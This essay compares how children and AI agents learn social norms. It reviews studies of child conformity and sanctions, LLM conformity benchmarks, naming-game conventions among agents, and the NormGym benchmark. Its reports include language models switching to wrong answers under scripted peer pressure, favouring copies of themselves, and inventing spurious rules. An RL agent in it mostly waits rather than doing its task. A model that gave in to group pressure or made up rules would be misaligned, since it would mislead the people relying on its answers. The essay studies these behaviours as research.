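Most children learn a group's customs from one person at a time, often an adult, so a child who complies may be respecting the custom or obeying the adult. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, a study at Duke University, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) tried to separate these motives.

In one study, 104 children aged about three and a half helped set up a pretend tea party. For each item, the child first pointed to a favourite. Then an informant on what appeared to be a live video call endorsed a less appealing option, such as vegetables instead of donuts. The informant presented some choices as a custom ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") and others as a personal wish ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack"). Half of the children saw an adult informant and half saw a six-year-old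 girl. Children counted as conforming only if they gave up their own favourite.

Children conformed in an average of 0.56 of two trials when the choice was a custom, and 0.37 of two when it was a wish. The gap appeared whether the informant was an adult or a girl, which is evidence against the view that children follow customs only because adults state them. Adult authority may still matter, because children conformed to the adult in an average of 1.13 of four trials and to the girl in 0.71. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to confirm or rule out a difference of this size (p = 0.08). In 2010, Rakoczy and colleagues found that young children preferred to learn the rules of games from adults rather than from other children.

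Most children kept their own favourite even when they heard about the custom, and they protested in only 6% of cases when a puppet later ignored the informant's choices. The wording also differed in several ways at once. "We", "always", "at Duke" and "this kind" all suggest a shared practice, and the experiment can't show which of them the children responded to.

### Language models in a majority

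Researchers have run many versions of Asch's experiment on language models. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced a benchmark called BenchForm and used it to test 11 models on 3,299 difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after seeing scripted answers from six other agents. The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong in the group.

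Across the largest model from each of five families, the conformity rate averaged 23.5% when the six agents simply gave the same wrong answer. It rose to 31.3% when the agents had answered earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, and to 47.2% when they had answered earlier questions incorrectly before giving the right one. The name "conformity" doesn't fit the last figure, because the model erred by disagreeing with a correct majority.

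It is fairer to compare how often each model switched to a wrong answer with how often it switched to a right one. The first column below covers questions the model got wrong when answering alone, and the second covers questions it got right.

| Model | Corrected itself when six agents were right | Went wrong when six agents were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
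| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2-7B followed the group almost regardless of what the group said, and Llama3.1-70B mostly ignored it. A good learner would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second, and no model came close.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* that frontier models also conform. They put the same question to a model many times, before and after showing it a manufactured consensus, and compared the two distributions of answers. This improves on asking only once, because a model's answer can change by chance and the change may be counted as conformity.

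It is less clear why the models conform. Weng and colleagues chose hard questions because people conform more when a task is difficult. But when a question is hard, agreement among six agents is real evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be responding sensibly. On easy questions the effect can disappear. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that no model conformed at a rate distinguishable from zero when a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer to a perceptual question. Telling them that this was Asch's experiment changed nothing for two Llama models but made gpt-oss-120B conform, presumably because its training data described the experiment and its famous result.

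Researchers could adapt the lamp in the children's booths into a better test for AI agents. They could give an agent the same question and peer answers in every trial, but tell it in some trials that the other agents will see its reply and in others that only the operator will. If its answers differed between the two conditions, the information in the peers' answers could not be the cause, because it would be the same in both.

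### Conventions that arise among agents

Tests of this kind cover factual questions, but other researchers have studied whether groups of language-model agents settle on shared practices of their own. In an early attempt, *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on a language model. A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, started with personal norms such as "no smoking indoors" and spoke up when they saw a norm broken. The others looked for norms in conversations and in what they observed, checked each one for consistency and for conflicts with norms they already held, and took the norms they accepted into account when planning.

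In every run, all the agents came to accept some norms and comply with them. One longtime smoker accepted the indoor smoking ban and later reminded another agent of it. Standards of what people ought to do spread more easily than habits such as shaking hands. But the prompts told the agents to look for norms, so it isn't surprising that they found some. None of the checks covered how many agents held a norm or where they had learned it, so one persistent campaigner could be enough to get a norm accepted.

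Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli gave agents less help in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). They used the naming game, in which two agents meet, each proposes a name for something, and both are rewarded if the names match. Each agent remembers its own past meetings and uses them to guess what its next partner will propose. No agent saw the whole population, but the agents converged on one name. The researchers also found a collective bias, in which some names became the convention more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference between them.

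The researchers then added committed agents that always proposed an alternative name. Each meeting with a committed agent gives an ordinary agent a reason to guess the new name next time. If enough ordinary agents switch, they also begin to hear the new name from each other, and the old convention collapses. The share of committed agents needed for this is called the critical mass. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, while estimates from real societies range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership. A critique argued that such results can't be distinguished from models reproducing material in their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answer that they set out to study how populations behave in an established experiment, and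 that small committed minorities did overturn conventions, as earlier theory and human experiments predicted.

An agent in the naming game gains by matching its partner. If it proposes the old name, it loses a point but has done nothing wrong. Five-year-olds, however, can treat departing from a rule as wrong, even when they invented the rule. Schmidt and colleagues mention a study in which children of that age made up their own rules for a joint task and then criticised anyone who broke them, as if the rules were objective facts.

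### Common practice and copied witnesses

A learner that only counts how often people do something can mistake a habit for a norm, or a common violation for permitted behaviour. If nearly everyone in an office eats lunch at their desk and shares passwords, an assistant that learned from the office's records might conclude that staff must eat at their desks and may share passwords, even though they are free to eat elsewhere and the rules forbid sharing passwords.

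Knowing what people approve of would help prevent both mistakes. Infants may already connect approval with what is common. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, found that 11-month-olds' pupils widened when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who behaved differently. Like looking times, pupil widening shows only what the babies expected, but an expectation about approval is closer to a norm than an expectation about behaviour alone. Older children may refuse to follow a majority that harms someone.

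Counting also goes wrong when the people or programs counted are not independent. Suppose an assistant wants to know whether a family bans phones at dinner and considers both answers equally likely. Each witness it asks is right 80% of the time. One "yes" favours the ban by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Five independent witnesses who all say "yes" favour it by 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose the witnesses are five copies of one model. In a share c of cases they all give the same answer because they draw on the same training, and that shared answer is right 80% of the time. In the remaining cases each judges separately. The odds in favour of the ban after five "yes" answers are then

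(0.8c + 0.8⁵(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.2⁵(1 − c))

| Share of cases in which the copies answer as one | Odds for the ban after five "yes" answers | Probability of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the evidence, and adding copies doesn't restore it. In the 50% case, a hundred unanimous copies give odds of 4 to 1, the same as a single witness. A split vote can be more informative. If four copies say "yes" and one says "no", they can't have answered as one, and the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1. That figure assumes, for simplicity, that the copies are either completely dependent or completely independent, but some disagreement is generally a sign that witnesses have judged for themselves.

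Three-year-olds who saw one puppet object to a proposed rule treated the rule as having little or no force. This response is reasonable when the question is whether a group has made an agreement, since a dissenter has not consented, however many others have. But when the question is whether a rule already exists, dismissing it because of one objection would ignore the good evidence that the others' agreement provides. An AI system needs to know which question it faces before it decides how to treat a dissenter's objection.

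Some models may also give too much weight to copies of themselves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tests models against seven peers who all give the same wrong answer, and reports that how much a model conforms depends on who its peers are. If models defer more to similar models, as the title suggests, they rely most on the peers whose answers add the least new information. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because the four that Strimling and colleagues tested tended to misjudge the same norms in the same direction. An assistant that has already heard from five copies of itself would learn more about the ban on phones by asking one member of the family.

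## Learning from disapproval and punishment

A family that bans phones at dinner may never mention the ban to a guest. The guest finds out when the daughter takes out her phone and her father frowns at her in front of everyone. The guest learns more from the frown than from seeing phones stay in pockets, since people may leave their phones alone because they are busy eating. The guest still has to work out whether the father objected to the phone or to something else, such as his daughter interrupting her grandmother, and whether the rest of the family would object too.

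### What children learn from someone else's punishment

A toddler who touches a hot heater can learn from the pain not to do it again, but hitting another child causes the toddler no pain. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, a study of children between 14 and 24 months, argues that children therefore depend especially on other people's reactions to learn that hitting is wrong.

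In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura tested whether children also learn from how people react to someone else's behavior. He showed 66 nursery-school children, aged about three and a half to six, a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Depending on the version, another adult rewarded the attacker, punished him or did nothing. When left alone with the doll, the children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks than the other two groups.

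Bandura then offered all the children a reward for showing what the adult had done. According to a textbook from Texas Wesleyan University, those who had seen the adult punished now reproduced the attacks as accurately as the others. A chart from the publisher Macmillan also shows that the children had learned more than they first performed. Seeing the punishment made children less likely to attack the doll but didn't stop them from learning how. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a university summary, adds that nobody had rewarded or punished the children themselves, which counts against theories that make reinforcement necessary for learning.

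The experiment doesn't show whether the children thought the attack was wrong or only expected the same punishment. The reward can't separate these explanations, because an adult who offers one for hitting a doll suggests that hitting it is both safe and allowed. A better test would have been whether the children objected when a puppet hit the doll.

The same doubt applies to younger children. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007), in *Emotional Eavesdropping*, had 18-month-olds watch one adult perform actions on objects while a second adult reacted either angrily or neutrally. The second adult then became neutral, and the infants could play with the objects. Infants who had seen her get angry were more hesitant to copy the actions when she could see them, but not when she was absent or had turned her back.

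These infants learned from a sanction aimed at someone else, but they seem to have learned only how to avoid annoying one person. Alternatively, they may have understood that the action was forbidden and done it anyway when they could get away with it, as adults sometimes do.

A norm has to matter to people other than the one who got angry. In the master's thesis *Will You Be Angry Too?*, Ruba (2016) tested whether 15-month-olds treat a tendency to get angry as specific to one person, and found that they generalised it to others. This may be a step towards understanding norms, but only a small one, because expecting people to be irritable is different from expecting them to object to a particular act.

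*The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, argues that young children use other people's emotional reactions as a guide to norms, but that the process is more than one-way conditioning. Children also have their own responses to what they see. When a caregiver reacts strongly to one child hitting another, a child who is watching may feel concern for the victim as well. Breaking an arbitrary convention, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on, has no victim, so the caregiver's reaction is the only clue.

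### Who punishes, and what praise implies

An observer can learn more from some punishers than from others. In *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. Observers saw either the short-changed player or an uninvolved third party punish an unfair split. In two experiments, third-party punishment did more to convince observers that unfair splits were unusual and unacceptable, and led them to share more themselves.

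A victim who hits back may simply be angry about the loss, while a bystander has lost nothing and is more likely to be upholding a standard. The experiments don't show at what age children begin to draw this distinction.

People seem to learn something different from praise than from the absence of punishment. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* finds that people who hear someone praised for an act infer that the act is uncommon and that nobody has to do it. The researchers suggest that a parent who praises a child for sharing may teach the child that sharing is optional. If so, an engineer who gives a robot a point for each courtesy and takes one away for each rude act is treating praise and punishment as opposites, although people interpret them in quite different ways.

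### An agent that learns what its group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from the punishment of others. They trained the agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning in two simulated worlds where agents can zap each other with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. A second zap before the mark fades removes the agent for another 25 steps and takes 10 points from it.

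An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is in range. The researchers count zapping as disapproval and not zapping as approval. They also make sanctions public by giving every agent a record of each opportunity, which includes what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped.

Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network Ψ that predicts whether the group would punish what it sees. If c is the punisher's view and z is 1 for a zap and 0 otherwise, training minimises the average of

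−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))

If the classifier gives a zap a probability of 0.9, its error is about 0.1 if the zap happens and about 2.3 if it doesn't. The classifier can predict zaps from a single frame because an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and an agent that has just eaten turns grey.

When the agent zaps someone, it gains an extra reward of α if its classifier puts the probability of group disapproval at 0.5 or more, and loses β if the probability is lower. In the main experiments, β was twice α. The agent gets no extra reward for not zapping or for complying with the norm. It learns to comply because other agents, each pursuing the same extra reward, zap it when it doesn't.

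In the first world, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents would do best to plant a single colour. But half of them get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them have an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the second world, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent again has an incentive to leave the work to others.

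Agents with classifiers did better in both games than agents without them. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the group's total reward rose even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. Over 10 runs of the cleaning game, the agents mostly settled on one kind of pollution and also earned more. They zapped each other about as often as agents without classifiers in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how they used punishment rather than from less punishment.

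The classifiers amplify whatever pattern of punishment happens to appear early. If a few agents start by zapping agents that plant green berries, others learn to predict this and join in. The method helps a group agree on a norm but not choose a good one, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

An agent may also zap a rival to reach a berry first, and the classifier has to treat that attack as disapproval. Observers of the dictator game gave less weight to a punisher with a personal stake, but these agents cannot. A robot that learned from every angry remark in a household could mistake one person's self-interest for the family's rules.

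Vinitsky and colleagues also removed parts of the design in the cleaning game to see which ones mattered. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than agents without classifiers but worse than agents with the public record. This matters for a household robot, which would see only some of what goes on.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once agents stop planting the wrong colour, nobody gets zapped for it, and the classifier unlearns the rule. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but a robot with a frozen classifier would go on objecting to phones at dinner after the family had dropped the ban.

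### Sanctions as messages

Four of the six researchers who built these agents later helped develop a theory that doesn't use rewards. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) treat a person as something like a language model, acting by completing patterns from their culture and memories. In effect, the person answers the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?"

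They define a sanction by its effect on these completions. Suppose in some context c a guest is more likely to check a phone than to leave it alone, so p(check | c) > p(leave | c). If adding the father's frown, s, reverses the order, so that p(check | c, s) < p(leave | c, s), the frown is a sanction. The definition doesn't require the guest to be the target of the frown. Their example is someone telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but it changes what the friend thinks is appropriate for a prime minister.

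In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty changes only the agent that receives it. Other agents can learn from it only if the designer gives them another way to do so, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with the public record and the classifier. The theory also holds that people learn what a sanction means. For example, a footballer has to know what a red card stands for before it can work as a punishment.

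The evidence from infants and from the dictator game supports the claim that sanctions inform observers, but it doesn't rule out a separate role for rewards and penalties. The 18-month-olds held back only when the angry adult could see them, which looks more like avoiding a penalty than following a rule. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but argue that pattern completion can explain these effects just as well and more simply. If each theory can describe the other's results in its own terms, it will be hard to decide between them using experiments on behaviour alone.

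The theory predicts that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms by observing sanctions. Because the theory represents people as language models, a natural test is to place a language model in an unfamiliar group and see whether it adopts the group's norms this way.

### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, using a benchmark in which an AI system joins a simulated community with a hidden rule. The community occupies a grid laid out as a café, library, bank or other public place. Its six to ten members, including the newcomer, belong to three groups, each with its own shirt colour. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

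Nothing physically stops an agent from breaking the rule. When it does, a red cross appears on it for one step, and it loses 20 points. Reaching a goal earns 10 points, each step costs 0.1 and each collision costs 5. The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had read about real cafés, and sorted them into four families:

- Access (12 norms) covers where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
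- Procedure (11 norms) covers how or when they may act. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) covers the shape of the queue, which may have to bend or zigzag.
- Allocation (11 norms) covers who gets what. For example, agents in orange shirts must sit at the top left.

Each model first spent 200 steps in the café. At every step it received a picture of the scene and a text description of the agents' positions, chose an action, and wrote its current guess at the norm with a confidence score. At least one other agent ignored the norm, so there were usually violations to learn from.

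The researchers then kept the model's final guess fixed and tested it in 300 new episodes. For each norm, three episodes took place in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a place the model hadn't seen. The researchers arranged each episode so that the shortest route would break the norm. Joint success is the percentage of episodes in which the model reached both goals without a violation. The table gives the results for the café.

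| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sol, given the rule | Best human result per norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All norms | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

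In unfamiliar places, the three models' overall scores fell to 51.3%, 40.7% and 16.7%. The four smaller models scored between 0% and 4.0% in either setting. Failure to reach the goals explains little of the leading models' shortfall. Opus 5, for example, had a task success rate of 95.7% when violations were ignored. When the researchers told Sol the rule, its joint success more than doubled, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

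Li and colleagues include the human results only to show that people can solve the tasks. Fifty adults each attempted two of 25 randomly chosen norms, about four attempts per norm, and the researchers report the best attempt at each. A player with an even chance of solving any norm would score about 94% if judged by the best of four attempts, so the human figure doesn't show that the average person would beat these models.

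They also trained agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, with one million steps for each norm. Without penalties, one version completed every task in the café but had a joint success rate of 6.7%, because it ignored the norms. With penalties for violations and collisions, its joint success rate rose to 8.0%, but its task success rate fell from 100% to 10.7%. It waited on more than half of its steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test episodes.

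Standing still is a reasonable response to these penalties if the agent doesn't know the rule. An agent that waits for 100 steps loses 10 points, while one that takes 30 steps to reach both goals and breaks the rule twice on the way ends up with −23. The children in Bandura's study, by contrast, copied fewer of the attacks after seeing the punishment, but could still reproduce them when offered a reward.

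### Which evidence the models used

To track how the models' guesses improved, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, rate them against the true norm. Thirty people reviewed a sample of these ratings and agreed or strongly agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of perfect. Despite this improvement, the models kept breaking the rules.

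The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after others complied. Most of the human players said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. Simulated Bayesian learners, such as those of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, can work out rules from compliance alone.

In one episode, Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without any penalty, but it revised this belief only at step 96, when it received a penalty itself. If the rule had been real and the group had punished only one breach in ten, the chance of 173 unpunished breaches would have been about 1 in 80 million.

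Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The text prompt reported a model's own violations of the norm, and the model's memory kept a record of them. Other agents' violations appeared only as a red cross that vanished from the picture after one step. The memory listed where the others had been but not whether anyone had penalised them. To use that evidence later, a model had to notice the small cross and record it in its own notes. Even so, Sol could have seen about three contradicting moves per step as they happened, none marked with a cross.

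The penalty itself is unlikely to explain why a model learned more from its own violations. A language model's weights don't change during this test, so losing 20 points can't reinforce anything. The model receives its own penalty and another agent's only as information, which is how Leibo and colleagues think of sanctions. On their theory, a newcomer should learn from either. The models' poor use of other agents' sanctions is evidence against treating current language models as good stand-ins for people here, although a red cross in a picture may be harder for them to use than a remark in words.

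The models also inferred too many rules. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when there was only one. Of the rules it stated, 43% were spurious and 29% repeated parts of its instructions, such as avoiding collisions. In one case it correctly worked out how the queue should bend, then added an exit route and several areas to avoid. This resembles the promiscuous normativity of three-year-olds, and in NormGym obeying a spurious rule loses few points. A ten-step detour to obey a rule loses 1 point whether or not the rule is real, while breaking a real rule loses 20, so the detour is worth taking if the rule has more than a 5% chance of being real.

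To test whether successful models were only imitating others, the researchers returned to eight norms that Sol had solved perfectly. They gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either using the same exit or alternating between moving and waiting. Nobody was penalized for departing from the habit. Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door.

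Li and colleagues report that Sol never mistook the habit for the norm. But in one of the two failures, Sol took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, so it did mistake the habit for a norm, though a different one. The test also covered only norms Sol had already mastered. A habit might interfere more when a model is still unsure of the rule.

### Training models to learn from others

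The researchers then tried to teach a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms better. They trained it on 33 norms and held out 17 others from the same families. In the first exercise, the model saw a history of events and had to pick the norm from a list. In the second, it had to choose an action that complied with the norm, and in the third, it had to judge whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm. A fourth exercise combined the second and third.

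| Training | Joint success on held-out norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Picking the norm | 3.9% |
| Choosing a compliant action | 2.0% |
| Judging another agent's move | 0% |
| Choosing and judging combined | 13.7% |

The model became considerably better at the exercises themselves, and its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4%, barely above chance, to 79.9%. Judging moves is close to what the classifier does in Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, but this skill alone did not improve the model's performance as a newcomer. The combined training did best, though the differences are small in absolute terms. With three café episodes for each of 17 norms, 13.7% is 7 successes out of 51, and 3.9% is 2. The main weakness remained after training, as the models still hardly revised their guesses when they saw how others behaved or what drew a penalty. A larger model might respond better to the same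 training.

### Comparing the models with children

Three-year-olds who saw an adult push a piece of junk in a particular way inferred a norm, although nobody had disapproved of anything. The models in NormGym look slow by comparison, since they had 200 steps and plenty of red crosses, but their task required accuracy. A newcomer in NormGym has to work out exactly how a queue bends or which door is closed to people in green shirts. There was no real rule about pushing junk, so the experiments with children showed how readily they infer norms, not how accurately.

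No children have taken part in NormGym, and some of its norms would probably be too hard for them to learn. For example, a three-year-old is unlikely to discover that nobody may move on turns divisible by three.

The simulated community is also simpler than a family or a nursery. Its other members follow scripts and never explain themselves or excuse a friend. The rule never changes, and every breach brings an immediate, public penalty, whereas a father may frown ten minutes later or wait until the guests have gone home. These simplifications make it easier to tell which act was punished, so the models might do worse in a real home. But people who disapprove often say why, and current models are much better with words than with red crosses. Models newer than the three leading ones tested already exist and could score higher.

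A direct comparison of children and models would need rules simple enough for a child and the same evidence for both. For example, researchers could show a child and a model the same short scene in which one character uses the left door and another scolds them for it. In some versions the scolder would be a bystander, and in others she would want to use the door herself. Then, while the scolder was out of the room, a puppet or a second agent would head for the left door, and the researchers would see whether the child or the model objected.

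## Learners who enforce norms on others

A girl whose mother tells her off for using the left door may soon tell her brother off for the same thing. He then learns norms from her, so her mistakes matter more. If she has misunderstood the rule, he will have to walk round to the other door unnecessarily.

### From being corrected to correcting

Hardecker and Tomasello (2017), in *From imitation to implementation*, tested 120 two- and three-year-olds to see whether children learn to enforce norms by watching an adult do it. Some saw an adult protest when either the child or someone else broke a norm, and others saw only a demonstration of the action.

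Two- and three-year-olds both protested more against a breach after seeing an adult object to it, no matter who had committed it the first time. Three-year-olds often protested even when they hadn't seen an adult do so, but two-year-olds rarely did. Only the three-year-olds also protested against a new action that didn't match the norm. The two-year-olds may have just copied an adult's response to one act. To object to a mistake that nobody has objected to before, a child has to compare it with the right way of doing things.

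Copying may also contribute indirectly to norm enforcement. *The ontogenetic emergence of normativity* (2023) measured how much 97 toddlers aged 18 months imitated, obeyed their mothers, showed distress after a transgression and protested. Toddlers who imitated more were also more obedient, but obedience didn't predict protest. Imitation predicted distress, and distress predicted protest. The researchers conclude that toddlers enforce norms because they have internalised them, not out of a habit of obeying. However, some toddlers may be more expressive than others, which would make them quicker both to get upset and to protest.

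### Enforcement in eight societies

Most research on children's enforcement comes from middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children lived in three cities (Leipzig, La Plata in Argentina and Pune in India) and five rural communities in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina.

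The children learned a game of sorting wooden blocks from a video in which a native speaker said "This is how you play this game." Half learned to sort by colour and half by shape. Each child first watched a peer who had learned the same rule. Then, in 188 new pairs, one child watched a peer who had learned the other rule, though neither knew that their rules differed.

Observers intervened about 3.5 times as often when the peer followed the other rule. This difference appeared in the averages for all eight societies, though it was less certain in Leipzig. Hai||om children in Namibia intervened most and Leipzig children least. The researchers had guessed that the Hai||om, who until recently lived by hunting and gathering, would intervene least, because such groups tend to tolerate disobedience in children. Much of the evidence on protest comes from German children, so it may understate how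 readily children elsewhere correct each other.

Children in the five rural communities clearly preferred commands such as "Don't do it" to remarks about the rule, while children in the cities used both about equally. Researchers who accept only explicit talk of rules as evidence that a child grasps a norm would underrate the rural children. The peers who followed the same rule always came first, so some of the increase in interventions may reflect children growing more comfortable with intervening.

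Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. Observers intervened an average of 22 times in those pairs and nine times in the others. Their persistence may have led the players to switch, or observers may have kept going because their partner was starting to respond. Either way, these 20 children gave up a rule they had learned correctly because another child was sure of a different one.

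### Rules that children make up themselves

Five-year-olds also enforce rules that they have invented together. *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (Wolf, Iva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inventing the rules together matters. The researchers asked 128 five-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. Some children invented it with the puppets and then played with them, others invented it alone and then played with the puppets, and a third group did both alone. A new puppet then played with the toy in the "wrong" way.

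The children protested at similar rates in every group. Presenting the task as creating a game with rules, instead of finding a way to play, made no apparent difference. In a second study, 64 three-year-olds also protested, but less often.

Children who had played alone protested even though they had no agreement to appeal to. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which three-year-olds rarely objected when a puppet that had slept through an agreement broke it. Children may feel that whoever invents a game gets to decide how it is played, which is closer to a claim of ownership than to a shared standard. Wolf and colleagues treat the protest as promiscuous normativity, a readiness to infer norms, which here extends from adults' actions to the child's own ideas.

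### What the enforcer gains

*Young children enforce social norms* notes that children have plenty of selfish reasons to follow norms, but that it is less clear why a three-year-old with nothing at stake should enforce them. One answer, from Schmidt and Rakoczy, is that a norm shapes what people expect of others as well as what they do themselves, so a child who accepts it needs no further benefit to have a reason to object when someone breaks it. Enforcing the norm could still benefit the child by giving them practice, strengthening their commitment to it or raising their standing in the group.

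The evidence that children get better at enforcing norms with practice is indirect. Two-year-olds enforced norms more after an adult had shown them how, so enforcement is at least partly learned. But they learned it by watching, and Hardecker and Tomasello didn't test whether correcting others made them better at it. Simulated groups seem to benefit from practising on silly rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, but that doesn't show that children do.

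Enforcing a rule might commit a child to following it, because a girl who has told her brother not to use the left door would look foolish using it herself. The study of toddlers doesn't support this, since the more obedient children weren't more likely to protest violations. But it is a weak test, because it measured whether the children obeyed their mothers, not whether they followed the norms they enforced. A better test would have some children correct a puppet while others watch an adult do it, then check whether each child follows the rule when alone.

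Chen and colleagues found with the dictator game that observers learn a standard exists when they see a bystander punish someone. Learning this is different from thinking more highly of the bystander.

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) studied how people respond to norm-breakers in real life in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*. People did not punish serious breaches more than minor ones, and they worried more about retaliation when the breach was serious. *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that scholars disagree about how much people punish others outside economic games when doing so leaves them worse off, and why.

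### When punishment upholds a bad norm

Punishment can sustain a norm whether or not the norm is useful. Suppose wearing a heavy hat reduces a villager's comfort by 1 unit and benefits nobody. If ten neighbours each take 0.2 units of comfort from anyone who goes bareheaded, that person loses 2 units, so even a villager who cares only about comfort will wear the hat. Boyd and Richerson (1992) reached this conclusion theoretically in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

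Norms that depend on punishment are vulnerable because somebody has to do the punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers provide a public good, so people who follow the rules but leave punishing to others can exploit them. A group could respond by punishing people who fail to punish, but this would sustain a pointless rule, such as a requirement to wear a certain hat, just as effectively as a useful one.

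Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested this with a variant of the public goods game. In the usual game, each player can keep their money or put some in a common pot, which the experimenters increase and share out equally. Contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor money, and players tend to contribute more when they can punish each other. Abbink and colleagues changed the returns so that contributing no longer benefited the group. In one version, each unit contributed returned 0.25 units to each of the four players, so the group gained nothing. In the other, it returned 0.2 units to each, so the group lost a fifth of what players contributed.

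When players could punish each other, they contributed 5.6 units per round in the first version, compared with 1.6 when they couldn't. In the second version, they contributed 3.4 units with punishment and 0.7 without. The extra contributions in that version cost each player about 10.8 units over 20 rounds, not counting what they spent on punishment. Of the 116 players who could punish, 72% did so at least once. Players never learned who had punished them, so nobody could have been punishing to gain a reputation.

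To test whether a norm explained this, the researchers showed other people the instructions for the wasteful version and paid them for correctly guessing how appropriate most people would rate each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. The players seem to have applied an everyday rule, that everybody should chip in, to a game where chipping in wasted money.

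Some of the raters also saw the record of a real game with punishment. Those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing (a correlation of magnitude 0.67 among 30 people). If the punishment caused this, onlookers learned from it that the wasteful norm was right. But the groups with more punishment may also have differed in other ways.

Rewards can have this effect too. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that wasteful contributions also rose when players could reward each other.

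### AI agents that report one another

Researchers have begun to give language-model agents ways to sanction each other. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested this in a public goods game and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less cooperative, according to *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026). Keeping one's money is the selfish choice in the usual version of that game, and extra reasoning may have helped the models find it.

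Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds, to study agents that report rule-breakers. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and compete for simulated users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake. At most about 225 fish regrow each round, so 20 agents that each take the maximum of 100 fish would exhaust the lake in two rounds.

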